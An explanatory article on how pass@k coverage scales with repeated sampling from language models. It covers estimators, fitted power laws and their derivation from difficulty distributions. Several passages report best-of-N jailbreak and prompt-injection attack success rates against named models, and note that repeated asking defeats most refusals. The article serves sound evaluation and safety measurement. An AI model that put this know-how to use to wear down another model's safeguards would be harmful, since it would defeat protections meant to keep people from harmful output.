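# Power laws in repeated sampling from language models and their reanalysis

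## Repeated sampling, coverage and the two kinds of curve

Repeated sampling means drawing many separate answers to the same problem from a language model and counting the problem as solved if any of them is correct. It works because the model's output is partly random. At each step, the model computes probabilities for the possible next pieces of text and picks one. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. The model can therefore answer a problem incorrectly in one run and correctly in another.

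Repeated sampling is crude, but it works well where a computer can check the answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects. The model resolved 15.9% of the issues when given one attempt at each, and 56% at least once when given 250. The best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%. By the same arithmetic, a model that refuses a harmful request 99 times in 100 will probably comply at least once if someone asks it several hundred times.

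Elementary probability predicts that the chance of a single problem remaining unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts. For sets of problems, researchers reported in 2024 that the unsolved share follows a power law, which falls much more slowly. Later work traced the difference to the unequal difficulty of the problems.

### Attempts, pass@k and coverage

An attempt is one complete try at a problem, graded as either a success or a failure. It can be long; on SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues count the model's entire back-and-forth with its code-editing tools as one attempt.

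The single-attempt success rate, written p, is the probability that one attempt at a given problem succeeds. It varies widely between problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested OpenAI's code-writing model Codex on 164 hand-written programming problems, and the three printed as examples have success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The success rate also depends on the model, the prompt and settings such as temperature. One small version of Codex did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt per problem, and at 0.8 with 100 attempts.

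Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The term applies to one problem or, averaged, to a whole set.

Coverage is the fraction of problems in a set for which at least one of k attempts succeeded. Someone who runs the experiment once can simply count it, whereas pass@k is a probability that nobody observes directly. The link between them takes two lines. Take m problems, and let X₁ be 1 if the first problem gets solved within k attempts and 0 if not, and so on up to Xₘ. Then:

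coverage = (X₁ + … + Xₘ) / m

expected coverage = (pass@k of problem 1 + … + pass@k of problem m) / m

The second line follows because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and the expected value of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. Expected coverage therefore equals average pass@k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) also give this proof in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They prefer to talk about success rates, because "coverage" suggests that each problem either is or is not solvable in k attempts.

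Safety researchers call pass@k the attack success rate at k, or ASR@k, when the "problem" is a harmful request and "success" is a harmful answer. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat each attempt as a chain in which an attacker writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge marks the reply 1 for harmful or 0 for not. Any of these steps can be random, so p here describes the whole chain. Changing the judge may change p even if the target model stays the same.

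The failure rate, one minus pass@k (or one minus ASR@k), is the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts. Most of what follows is easier to see in the failure rate than in the success rate.

### One problem, many attempts

Suppose every attempt at a problem succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

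pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt (p = 0.01), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^k. That probability is about 9.6% for 10 attempts, 63.4% for 100 and 99.996% for 1,000.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) proves that pass@k always lies between about 0.63 and 1 times the smaller of kp and 1. The chance of success is therefore roughly kp while k is well below 1/p, and success becomes likely once k gets near 1/p. For the Codex problem with p = 0.005, 1/p is 200, and the formula gives a 39% chance of success in 100 attempts and 63% in 200.

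The formula holds only for independent attempts with a fixed success probability p. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) list three cases it does not cover: a model that reflects on its earlier answers, a program that repairs its code after reading the error messages, and an attacker who adapts each prompt to the last refusal. In each case, the chance of success changes over successive attempts. The assumption suits Brown and colleagues' experiments well because they kept attempts isolated from one another and used the same prompt and settings throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that "independent attempts" is not quite right for the jailbreak records they reanalysed, because the original experimenters drew attempts in batches and stopped at the first success.

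### Estimating pass@k from a finite number of attempts

In practice researchers make n attempts at a problem, count c successes, and have to work back to pass@k. The obvious way to measure pass@100 is to make 100 attempts and note whether any succeeded. That yields a bare yes or no for each problem, and Chen and colleagues warn that the result can be very noisy. Their remedy is to make more than k attempts and use all of them:

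estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The denominator counts every group of k attempts out of the n on record, and the numerator counts the groups that contain only failures. The estimate is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen group of k attempts contains at least one success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it the same way.

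For example, suppose n = 4, c = 1 and k = 2. The four attempts form six possible pairs, three of which leave out the one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true pass@k. The attempts in any group of k all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected fraction of groups with no success is also (1 − p)^k.

The shortcut of putting the measured rate c/n straight into the formula for a single problem gives an estimate that is too low on average for any k above 1. In the small case it gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375 instead of 0.5. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to drawing with replacement, because the shortcut allows a pair to consist of the same failed answer twice, which no real pair of attempts could. Averaging over many experiments does not remove the error. For k = 2 the average shortfall is p(1 −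 p)/n. There is also a shortfall at every larger k, because the curve (1 − p)^k bends upwards, so errors in p that cancel on average still raise the average failure rate. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the gap had not fully closed even when n was more than five times k. The shortcut can therefore make one model look better than another merely because it was sampled more.

The unbiased estimator exists only when n is at least k, as Kazdan and colleagues stress, so it cannot estimate pass@10,000 from 100 attempts. Estimating pass@k for k above n requires a statistical model, and much of the later argument is about which one to use. The estimator also gets noisier as k approaches n, and at k = n it is simply 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 for k up to 100. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) works out the worst-case error and settles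 on an n of two to four times k.

When a problem has no successes (c = 0), the estimate is 0 for every k, whether the problem is impossible for the model or just very hard. Brown and colleagues got no correct solutions from any Pythia model on a set of competitive programming problems, with 10,000 attempts per problem. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts is good evidence that p is small but very poor evidence that p is zero, because a problem with p = 1/100,000 would give the same result about nine times in ten.

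### Exponential and power-law decay

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its failure rate after k attempts is (1 − p)^k. This is exponential decay, because each further attempt multiplies the failure rate by the same factor. A power law has the form a × k^(−b), where a and b are positive constants and b, the exponent, sets how fast the curve falls. Here k is the base, so each doubling of k multiplies the failure rate by the same factor, and each further attempt reduces it by a smaller proportion than the last.

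Under exponential decay, halving the failure rate always takes the same number of extra attempts, which is 69 when p = 0.01. Under a power law, it always takes multiplying the total number of attempts by the same factor, 2^(1/b). The total has to double when b = 1, quadruple when b = 0.5, and grow about tenfold when b = 0.3. The table starts both curves at a failure rate of one half after 69 attempts.

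| Failure rate | Total attempts, exponential (p = 0.01) | Total attempts, power law (b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 69 | 69 |
| 1/4 | 138 | about 700 |
| 1/8 | 207 | about 7,000 |
| 1/16 | 276 | about 71,000 |

In the exponential column, someone who pays per attempt can soon eliminate the remaining failures by spending more. In the power-law column, each halving of the failure rate takes ten times the budget, and some failures always remain. A company worried about jailbreaks would prefer the power law, because a slowly falling failure rate means that some harmful requests keep failing over many attempts.

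The two curves are easiest to tell apart on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. If both axes are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line with slope −b, while an exponential starts almost flat and bends downwards ever more steeply. The exponential's slope at k attempts is roughly −kp, so for p = 0.01 it is −0.1 at ten attempts, −1 at a hundred and −10 at a thousand. If only the vertical axis is logarithmic, the exponential is a straight line and the power law flattens out. A short stretch of either curve can look like the other, so claims of a power law need data over several powers of ten in k.

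Papers in this area often plot the negative logarithm of pass@k instead of the failure rate. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the two nearly coincide when the failure rate x is small, because −log(1 − x) is then close to x. A failure rate of 0.05 becomes 0.051, but 0.9 becomes 2.3, so the two plots can look quite different at small k, when most problems are still unsolved.

Measured averages can differ greatly from the single-problem formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had been an independent draw with the same success probability, p =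 0.047, the formula would give 38% at ten attempts, fairly close to the measured rate, and over 99% at a hundred, far above it. Such a shortfall would be expected if some targets were much harder than others, but three figures cannot establish a power law, and attackers who learn from their failures would break the assumption of independent draws.

### Two meanings of "best-of-N"

The phrase "best-of-N" is common in this literature and has two meanings. N is the number of attempts, written k here.

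Feng and colleagues' work on jailbreaks counts a set of N attempts as a success if any one of them succeeds, which is the same measure as pass@k. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that already knows the tests and picks the best of the k answers. A computer can make that selection for formal proofs or for code with a good test suite. An attacker who wants one harmful answer can often make it too, by reading the replies.

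In other work, a selector has to choose a single answer without knowing which ones are right. It might use a reward model, which is a second model trained to score answers, or a vote among the answers. Chen and colleagues measured the difference between producing a correct answer and selecting one, using a further-trained version of Codex. One attempt solved 37.7% of the problems. With 100 attempts, at least one answer was correct for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the answer whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average solved only 44.5%. Brown and colleagues call the ability to produce a correct answer coverage and the ability to select it precision. Coverage limits the share of problems that can be solved, because no selector can pick a correct answer that the model never produced.

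The reported power laws, and nearly all of the argument about them, concern whether at least one sample succeeds. When one answer must be selected without a perfect checker, the success rate follows different curves, which tend to level off early.

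## The curve fits that first reported power laws

In 2024, two groups of researchers sampled language models up to 10,000 times on each problem in a set, averaged the success rates, and reported that the averages followed a power law. Brown and colleagues studied mathematics and programming, and Hughes and colleagues studied jailbreaks.

### Five tasks, up to 10,000 attempts per problem

Repeated sampling was not new. AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, had kept improving up to a million attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues wanted to measure the effect systematically, across several kinds of task, model and budget. They chose five tasks:

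| Task | Problems | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 128 | The final answer matches the key |
| MATH (harder word problems) | 128 | The final answer matches the key |
| MiniF2F-MATH (theorems in the proof language Lean) | 130 | Lean accepts the proof |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | 140 | The program passes the test cases |
| SWE-bench Lite (issues from software projects) | 300 | The code passes the project's tests |

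On the first four tasks, they ran two of Meta's models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 10,000 times per problem. ("8B" means 8 billion parameters.) The SWE-bench issues were too long for Llama-3, so they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct for those and stopped at 250 attempts to limit the cost. They then repeated MATH and CodeContests with a wider range of models, including Google's Gemma 2B and 7B and eight models from the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

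In *Monkey Business*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues computed pass@k for each k with the unbiased estimator, so all the points on a curve come from the same pool of samples. They released the samples for every task except SWE-bench Lite, and most of the later reanalysis uses them.

### How far coverage rose

Coverage rose smoothly with k on all five tasks, and some of the sharpest rises came from the smallest models. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000, a more than 300-fold increase. On MATH, Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57% over the same range. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of the MATH problems with 100 attempts and 98.44%, all but two of the 128, with 10,000.

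OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the Llama and DeepSeek models on every task when each model had one attempt, but the other models all overtook GPT-4o's single-attempt score when given enough attempts. Repeated attempts with a weaker model could also cost less. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model resolved 29.6% of issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue resolved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

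These figures depend on the accuracy of the checkers. On GSM8K and MATH, the checker tests only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a lucky guess. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers on GSM8K and judged it valid in 96 cases. This is reassuring for Llama, but it does not show how much guessing contributed to the 57% that a far smaller Pythia model reached on MATH. On SWE-bench Lite, 34 of the 300 issues had tests that could give different results for the same code on different runs, but removing those issues left the trend unchanged.

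### The formula and how well it fitted

To describe the curves, Brown and colleagues borrowed a formula from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which had used it to relate success on coding problems to the amount of training. With c for coverage, they wrote

log(c) ≈ a × k^b

and so c ≈ exp(a × k^b), which they call an exponentiated power law. Coverage is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and climbs towards zero as k grows. In this notation a and b are therefore both negative. Schaeffer and colleagues write the same relation with positive constants:

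−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

The straight line on logarithmic axes is therefore in −log(pass@k), not in the failure rate.

Brown and colleagues took about 40 values of k, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale up to 10,000, and used a standard routine to find the a and b that came closest to the measured coverage. They had no theory that predicted this formula, but chose it because it had worked elsewhere. They reported that it worked for most of their tasks and models.

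They also wrote that the fits are less exact than the scaling laws for training, which relate a model's error to the computing power used to train it. The worst fit was for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, where the curve clearly departs from the formula. They called the results "encouraging early evidence", a more modest claim than readers might infer from the phrase "inference-time scaling laws" in their abstract.

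The formula also assumes that the model will eventually solve every problem, because exp(a × k^b) approaches 1 as k grows. But Llama-3-70B-Instruct's measured coverage on GSM8K stopped at 127 of 128 problems. The answer key for the remaining problem was wrong, and the model did not match that wrong answer once in 10,000 attempts.

Brown and colleagues also compared models within the same family. Plotted against the logarithm of k, the models' coverage curves looked like S-curves with the same steepness but different starting points. When they shifted the curves sideways so that all of them passed through the same point, the shapes were similar. This means that a small model needs roughly the same multiple of attempts as a larger one in its family to go from one level of coverage to another, although the larger model starts with higher coverage.

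### The same formula for jailbreaks

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* by Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the same power-law form for repeated jailbreak attempts. The problems were 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, with up to 10,000 attempts at each.

Schaeffer and colleagues, whose team included members of both 2024 groups, later published fitted constants for a subset of each study. The subsets were the Pythia models' results on MATH and the text-based jailbreaks. They chose a and b to minimise the squared error in −log(pass@k), or in −log(ASR@k) for the jailbreaks. Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law under repeated jailbreaking. The table gives a selection of the other models, and its last three columns are calculated from a and b.

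| Model and test | a | b | Fitted success rate, k = 1 | Fitted success rate, k = 10,000 | Multiple of k that halves −log(pass@k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, MATH | 8.026 | 0.194 | 0.03% | 26% | 36 |
| Pythia 160M, MATH | 6.591 | 0.280 | 0.14% | 61% | 12 |
| Pythia 12B, MATH | 4.113 | 0.370 | 1.6% | 87% | 6.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, jailbreaks | 6.296 | 0.256 | 0.18% | 55% | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jailbreaks | 3.436 | 0.312 | 3.2% | 82% | 9 |
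| GPT-4o, jailbreaks | 3.639 | 0.395 | 2.6% | 91% | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini, jailbreaks | 3.637 | 0.492 | 2.6% | 96% | 4 |

### What a and b mean

At k = 1 the formula reduces to −log(pass@1) = a, so the fitted single-attempt success rate, averaged over the set, is e^(−a). A larger a therefore means a lower initial success rate. For Pythia 70M, a is 8.026, which gives a rate of about 3 in 10,000.

Halving −log(pass@k) takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, so a smaller exponent b means slower improvement. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that when the exponent is small, each halving takes as many new attempts as all the earlier ones combined. With the exponents in the table, it takes considerably more. After 1,000 attempts per problem, halving −log(pass@k) takes a total of about 6,500 attempts with Pythia 12B and about 36,000 with Pythia 70M.

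For jailbreaks, a developer wants a high a and a low b. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have almost the same a, so their fitted curves both start at a 2.6% success rate for a single attempt. At 10,000 attempts, the curves put the share of requests still unanswered at about 9% for GPT-4o and 4% for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is slightly less resistant than either to a single attempt, but more resistant than both at 10,000 because its b is lower. Ranking models by their resistance to a single attempt can therefore give the wrong order for an attacker who makes thousands.

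The fitted rates only approximate the measured ones. For Pythia 160M, Brown and colleagues measured 0.27% at one attempt and 57% at 10,000, while the fit gives 0.14% and 61%. The fit is off by a factor of two at one end and by four percentage points at the other, which is decent for a curve with two constants over a 10,000-fold range of attempts.

For the weaker models, the difference between −log(pass@k) and the failure rate matters even at the largest budgets. According to the fit, Pythia 70M still fails on about 74% of the problems after 10,000 attempts. Its failure rate has barely begun to fall, so it doesn't show a power law yet.

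The Pythia exponents are also hard to reconcile with the finding about model families. If the curves were exact power laws and exact sideways shifts of one another, b would be the same for every model in the family, and only a would differ. But b nearly doubles between the smallest Pythia and the largest, so at least one of the two descriptions must be approximate. A likely reason is that the curves steepen as coverage rises, so a larger model, which is further along the same curve, gets a larger b.

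### What a straight line can and cannot establish

A good fit over four powers of ten rules out some explanations of the curve, including a single exponential shared by all the problems. If every MATH problem were equally hard for Pythia 160M, with a success rate of 0.27% per attempt, coverage would pass 90% by 1,000 attempts and be practically complete by 10,000. Measured coverage at 10,000 attempts was 57%. The fitted line also summarizes the data compactly and is safe enough for estimating values between the measured points.

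Over a short range, though, an exponential can look like a power law. Suppose all the problems in a set are equally hard, so the failure rate falls exponentially with k. While successes are still rare, each doubling of k nearly doubles coverage and so lowers −log(pass@k) by about 0.69. If −log(pass@k) starts at 8, its values at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 attempts are roughly 8.0, 7.3, 6.6, 5.9 and 5.2. On logarithmic axes, these five points lie close to the line for a power law with b of about 0.15.

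The other end of the curve has a different weakness because very few problems determine it. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98.44% on the 128 MATH problems, two were left, and solving one more would have halved the failure rate. The last stretch of a curve like this therefore reflects one or two particular problems more than any general law.

Extending the line beyond the data is even riskier. Kazdan and colleagues identify some statistical faults in fitting lines to such curves, and also point out that the slope at small k may differ from the eventual slope. This can happen when the failure rate is the sum of two power laws, a large one that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly. For example, if the failure rate is 0.9 × k^(−0.8) + 0.02 × k^(−0.2), the first term accounts for over 90% of the failures at ten attempts, but the second accounts for about 85% at 10,000. A line drawn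 through the values at k = 1 and k = 100 predicts a failure rate of 0.10% at 10,000 attempts, while the true value is 0.37%, nearly four times as high.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that more problems would not necessarily help. Suppose evaluators make 64 attempts at each problem and count the successes. If the problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is a power law for large k. Singh and Singh construct a second set of problems, with a limited number of distinct success rates, that gives exactly the same distribution of success counts at 64 attempts but whose failure rate eventually falls exponentially. Telling the two apart requires more attempts at each problem, however many problems are tested.

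They then checked how much this matters in four cases from Brown and colleagues' published samples. They asked what evaluators could have concluded about k = 1,000 from only 16 attempts per problem, even with an unlimited supply of similar problems. The highest failure rate compatible with the counts was 1.5 times the lowest in the mildest case and over 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. Increasing the budget to 64 attempts per problem shrank the uncertainty in the two MATH cases to about 3%.

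Brown and colleagues measured the curves directly up to 10,000 attempts, so extrapolation is needed only beyond that point. There, the failure rate depends on problems that the model solves less than about once in 10,000 attempts, and the samples contain few or no successes on those problems.

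## How averaging exponential curves produces a power law

With independent attempts, each problem's failure rate falls exponentially, yet the averages across problems in the 2024 data seemed to fall as power laws. It isn't obvious how averaging exponential curves could produce one that falls more slowly.

Schaeffer and colleagues posed this puzzle in February 2025 and explained it with the difficulty distribution, which is how single-attempt success rates are spread over the problems in a set. If some problems are far harder than others, the curves fall at very different times, and the average keeps falling slowly as long as harder problems remain.

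### Three groups of problems

Suppose a third of the problems in a set have p = 0.1, a third have p = 0.01 and a third have p = 0.001.

| k | Failure rate, p = 0.1 | Failure rate, p = 0.01 | Failure rate, p = 0.001 | Average failure rate | Average p of the problems still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.0036 |
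| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.00005 | 0.000015 | 0.0010 |

Each group's failure rate stays high until k nears 1/p, then drops sharply. The average falls much more gradually up to 1,000 attempts, because when an easier group is nearly all solved, a harder one is still mostly unsolved. Beyond that point no harder group remains, so the average drops sharply too.

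The last column shows the proportion by which one more attempt reduces the failure rate, which equals the average p of the problems still unsolved. For a single problem this proportion is constant, so its curve is exponential. In a mixed set, the easy problems tend to be solved first and the remaining ones are increasingly hard, so the proportion falls from 2% after ten attempts to 0.1% after a thousand.

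This average is not yet a power law, because between 10 and 1,000 attempts it drops by about 0.3 for every tenfold increase in k, rather than by a constant factor. For that, each harder group has to be smaller than the last by a constant factor. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on without end. The average failure rate is then 0.65, 0.33, 0.16 and 0.08 at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. It halves with every tenfold increase in k, which is a power law with b = 0.30, apart from a ripple of a few per cent caused by the gaps between groups.

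### A continuous range of difficulty

Real problems do not come in such tidy groups, so the mathematics uses a density f(p), a curve whose area between any two values of p is the share of problems with success rates in that range. The average failure rate becomes an integral:

failure rate at k = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

The easiest case is a uniform distribution, in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and f(p) = 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k, which is exactly 1/(k + 1). This gives a failure rate of 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. For large k, it approaches a power law with b = 1.

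A rough argument gives nearly the same answer without calculus. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k but not those with p well below it. Under a uniform distribution, the share of problems with p below 1/k is 1/k.

The same argument works when the whole set is harder. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the share below 1/k is 10/k, and the failure rate is close to 10/k once k is well above 10. The model now needs about ten times as many attempts to reach a given low failure rate, but the exponent is still 1.

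### The beta distribution, step by step

The uniform distribution always gives b = 1, while the exponents fitted to the 2024 data lay between about 0.2 and 0.5. The beta distribution allows any positive exponent. Its density is

f(p) = p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where α and β are positive numbers and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total area 1. A small α piles up problems near p = 0, and a large β makes problems near p = 1 rare. The constant can be written with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers, so that Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for a whole number n:

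B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β) / Γ(α + β)

To find the failure rate, multiply the density by (1 − p)^k and integrate. The extra factor merely raises the power of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the integrand has the same form as before, with β + k in place of β. Its area is B(α, β + k), which gives

failure rate at k = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + k)]

This formula is exact for every k. When α = β = 1, the distribution is uniform and the formula reduces to k!/(k + 1)! = 1/(k + 1).

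For large k, only the ratio Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k) changes. When α is a whole number, the ratio is one divided by a product of α factors, each close to k, so it is close to k^(−α). The same approximation holds for fractional α. Therefore

failure rate at k ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

The exponent b equals α, and β affects only the constant in front.

If success rates follow a beta distribution, the problems still unsolved after k attempts have an average success rate of α/(α + β + k). With α = 0.3 and β = 3, this average starts at 9%, falls to 0.3% after 100 attempts and reaches 0.003% after 10,000. Once k is large, each further attempt removes about α/k of the remaining failures, and a curve that shrinks by that proportion at each step is a power law with exponent α.

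"Large k" means large compared with β. With α = 0.35 and β = 20, the power law gives a failure rate of 0.99 after 20 attempts, while the exact formula gives 0.78. By 1,000 attempts, both give 0.25. A line fitted to the early part of such a curve would therefore be too shallow.

### Why only the hardest problems set the exponent

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the beta result is one instance of a general rule. What matters is the left tail, the part of the difficulty distribution close to zero. Their first theorem says that if the density near zero behaves like a power of p, the average failure rate eventually behaves like a power of k. In symbols, suppose that for small p

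f(p) = C × p^(b−1) + a remainder that shrinks faster, by at least some extra power of p

with C and b positive. Then, for large k,

−log(pass@k) ~ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The failure rate itself has the same limit, because the two measures nearly coincide once failures are rare.

The proof splits the problems at a success rate of a few times 1/k. A problem with p above c/k fails k times in a row with probability at most e^(−c), which for c = 20 is about two in a billion. Nearly all remaining failures therefore come from problems with p of the order of 1/k or less. For these, (1 − p)^k is very close to e^(−kp), and the density is very close to C × p^(b−1). Substituting u = kp gives

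∫ C × p^(b−1) × e^(−kp) dp = C × k^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) × e^(−u) du = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

with u running from 0 to infinity, since that last integral is the definition of Γ(b). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reaches the same result in a few lines with the same substitution.

Schaeffer and colleagues give little detail on one step of the proof. For a fixed c, the main part shrinks as k grows but the bound e^(−c) on the neglected part does not, so the neglected part could in principle end up larger. Letting c grow slowly, as a multiple of log k, fixes this. The neglected part then shrinks faster than k^(−b), so the theorem still holds.

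The second theorem runs the other way. If −log(pass@k) ~ A × k^(−b) for large k, then near zero

f(p) ~ [A / Γ(b)] × p^(b−1)

Inferring from a power law that the density behaves like a multiple of p^(b−1) near zero requires some regularity conditions. No positive fraction of problems can have p exactly 0, and the density must be continuous near zero and free of wild oscillations. A density like p^(b−1) × (1 + ½ sin(1/p)), suitably scaled, shows why oscillations matter. It oscillates ever faster as p approaches zero and never settles to a multiple of p^(b−1), but the integral smooths out the oscillations, so the failure rate still follows a power law.

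The converse requires fewer conditions when it concerns the share of problems below a threshold instead of the density, because Karamata's Tauberian theorem, a classical result, then proves it without a condition on oscillations. Singh and Singh define the left tail by this share. If the share of problems with success rates below x is about D × x^b for small x, the failure rate for large k is about D × Γ(b + 1) × k^(−b). For b between 0 and 1, Γ(b + 1) lies between 0.89 and 1. The failure rate is therefore within about 12% of the share of problems with success rates below 1/k, so the rough argument from the uniform case is quite accurate.

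A power-law curve can thus be read as a count of hard problems. With b = 0.37, the exponent fitted to Pythia 12B on MATH, about 43% of the problems below the threshold would remain below it each time it was reduced tenfold. With b = 0.49, the exponent for jailbreaks of GPT-4o mini, about 32% would remain. Both percentages assume that the fitted exponents describe the left tail and not just a temporary slope in the curve.

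An exponent b below 1 requires the density to rise without limit as the success rate approaches zero. At b = 1 the density levels off at a positive value, and above 1 it falls to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues note that any continuous density with a finite, positive value at zero gives b = 1, so a power law is not very surprising when success rates vary smoothly down to zero. Low exponents are more informative because they imply a large surplus of very hard problems.

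### Difficulty distributions that give no power law

If all the problems have the same success rate p, the average failure rate after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. If difficulty varies but every problem has a success rate of at least some positive number m, the average must still eventually fall exponentially. Each problem's failure rate is at most (1 − m)^k, so the average is too.

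Schaeffer and colleagues work out two examples. A uniform distribution that starts at m instead of zero gives a failure rate proportional to (1 − m)^(k+1)/(k + 1) for large k. The reciprocal distribution, whose density is proportional to 1/p between two positive limits, gives a failure rate close to (1 − m)^k/k. The reciprocal distribution has equal numbers of problems in each tenfold range of p, so the three groups at the start of this section are a coarse version of it. The average for those groups appeared to fall slowly until k passed 1,000, the value of 1/m, which shows how late the exponential fall can begin.

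A density can also extend to zero but have too little mass nearby to produce a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), which adapts the theorem for work on reinforcement learning, considers densities that vanish at least as fast as e^(−c/p^s) near zero, with c and s positive. A problem set with such a density contains arbitrarily hard problems, but very few of them. The failure rate then falls faster than any power law, though it can fall more slowly than an exponential. For s = 1 it falls roughly like e^(−2√(ck)), so k has to quadruple to square the failure rate, whereas under exponential decay it would only have to double.

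At the other extreme, the left tail can be too thick to produce a power law. If the share of problems with success rates below x is 1/log(1/x) for small x, the failure rate after k attempts falls more slowly than any power law. It is roughly 1/log k, so squaring the number of attempts only halves it.

| Difficulty distribution | Failure rate at large k | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|
| The same p for every problem | (1 − p)^k | none, exponential |
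| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/(k + 1) | 1 |
| Uniform from 0 to h | about 1/(hk) | 1 |
| Beta(α, β) | about [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α) | α |
| Kumaraswamy(α, β), a close relative of the beta | about αβΓ(α) × k^(−α) | α |
| Uniform from m to h, with m above 0 | about (1 − m)^(k+1) / [(h − m)(k + 1)] | none, exponential in the end |
| Density like e^(−c/p) near zero | roughly e^(−2√(ck)) | none, faster than any power law |
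| Share below x equal to 1/log(1/x) | roughly 1/log k | none, slower than any power law |

These results all concern the limit of large k. Any finite set of solvable problems has a smallest success rate, so its averaged curve must eventually fall exponentially, and a power law can describe it only over a limited range of k. The theory also explains how a model can depart from a power law within the measured range. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute Llama 3 8B's rapid failure under repeated jailbreaking to the lack of a left tail in its distribution of success rates.

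### What "heavy-tailed" refers to

Schaeffer and colleagues write that the power law appears when the distribution of single-attempt success probabilities is "heavy tailed". Here, this means that an unusual number of the probabilities are close to zero. The phrase can mislead because it usually describes a quantity, such as personal wealth, that takes extremely large values more often than any exponential curve would allow, whereas a success probability cannot exceed 1.

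The number of attempts until the first success, T, is the quantity with the heavy tail. For a problem picked at random from the set, the probability that T exceeds k is the probability that the first k attempts all fail, which is the average failure rate at k. If that rate falls as a power law in k, T is heavy-tailed in the usual sense. A success probability of p = 1/1,000,000 is not unusual as a value of p, but a problem with that p takes a million attempts on average to solve.

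On a single problem, the mean of T is 1/p. Over the whole set, the mean is the sum of the failure rates at k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is infinite for a power law with b of 1 or less. Under a beta distribution, the mean is (α + β − 1)/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The uniform distribution is at the boundary, with α = 1. Half of all problems are then solved on the first attempt, but a few take so long that the mean number of attempts is infinite.

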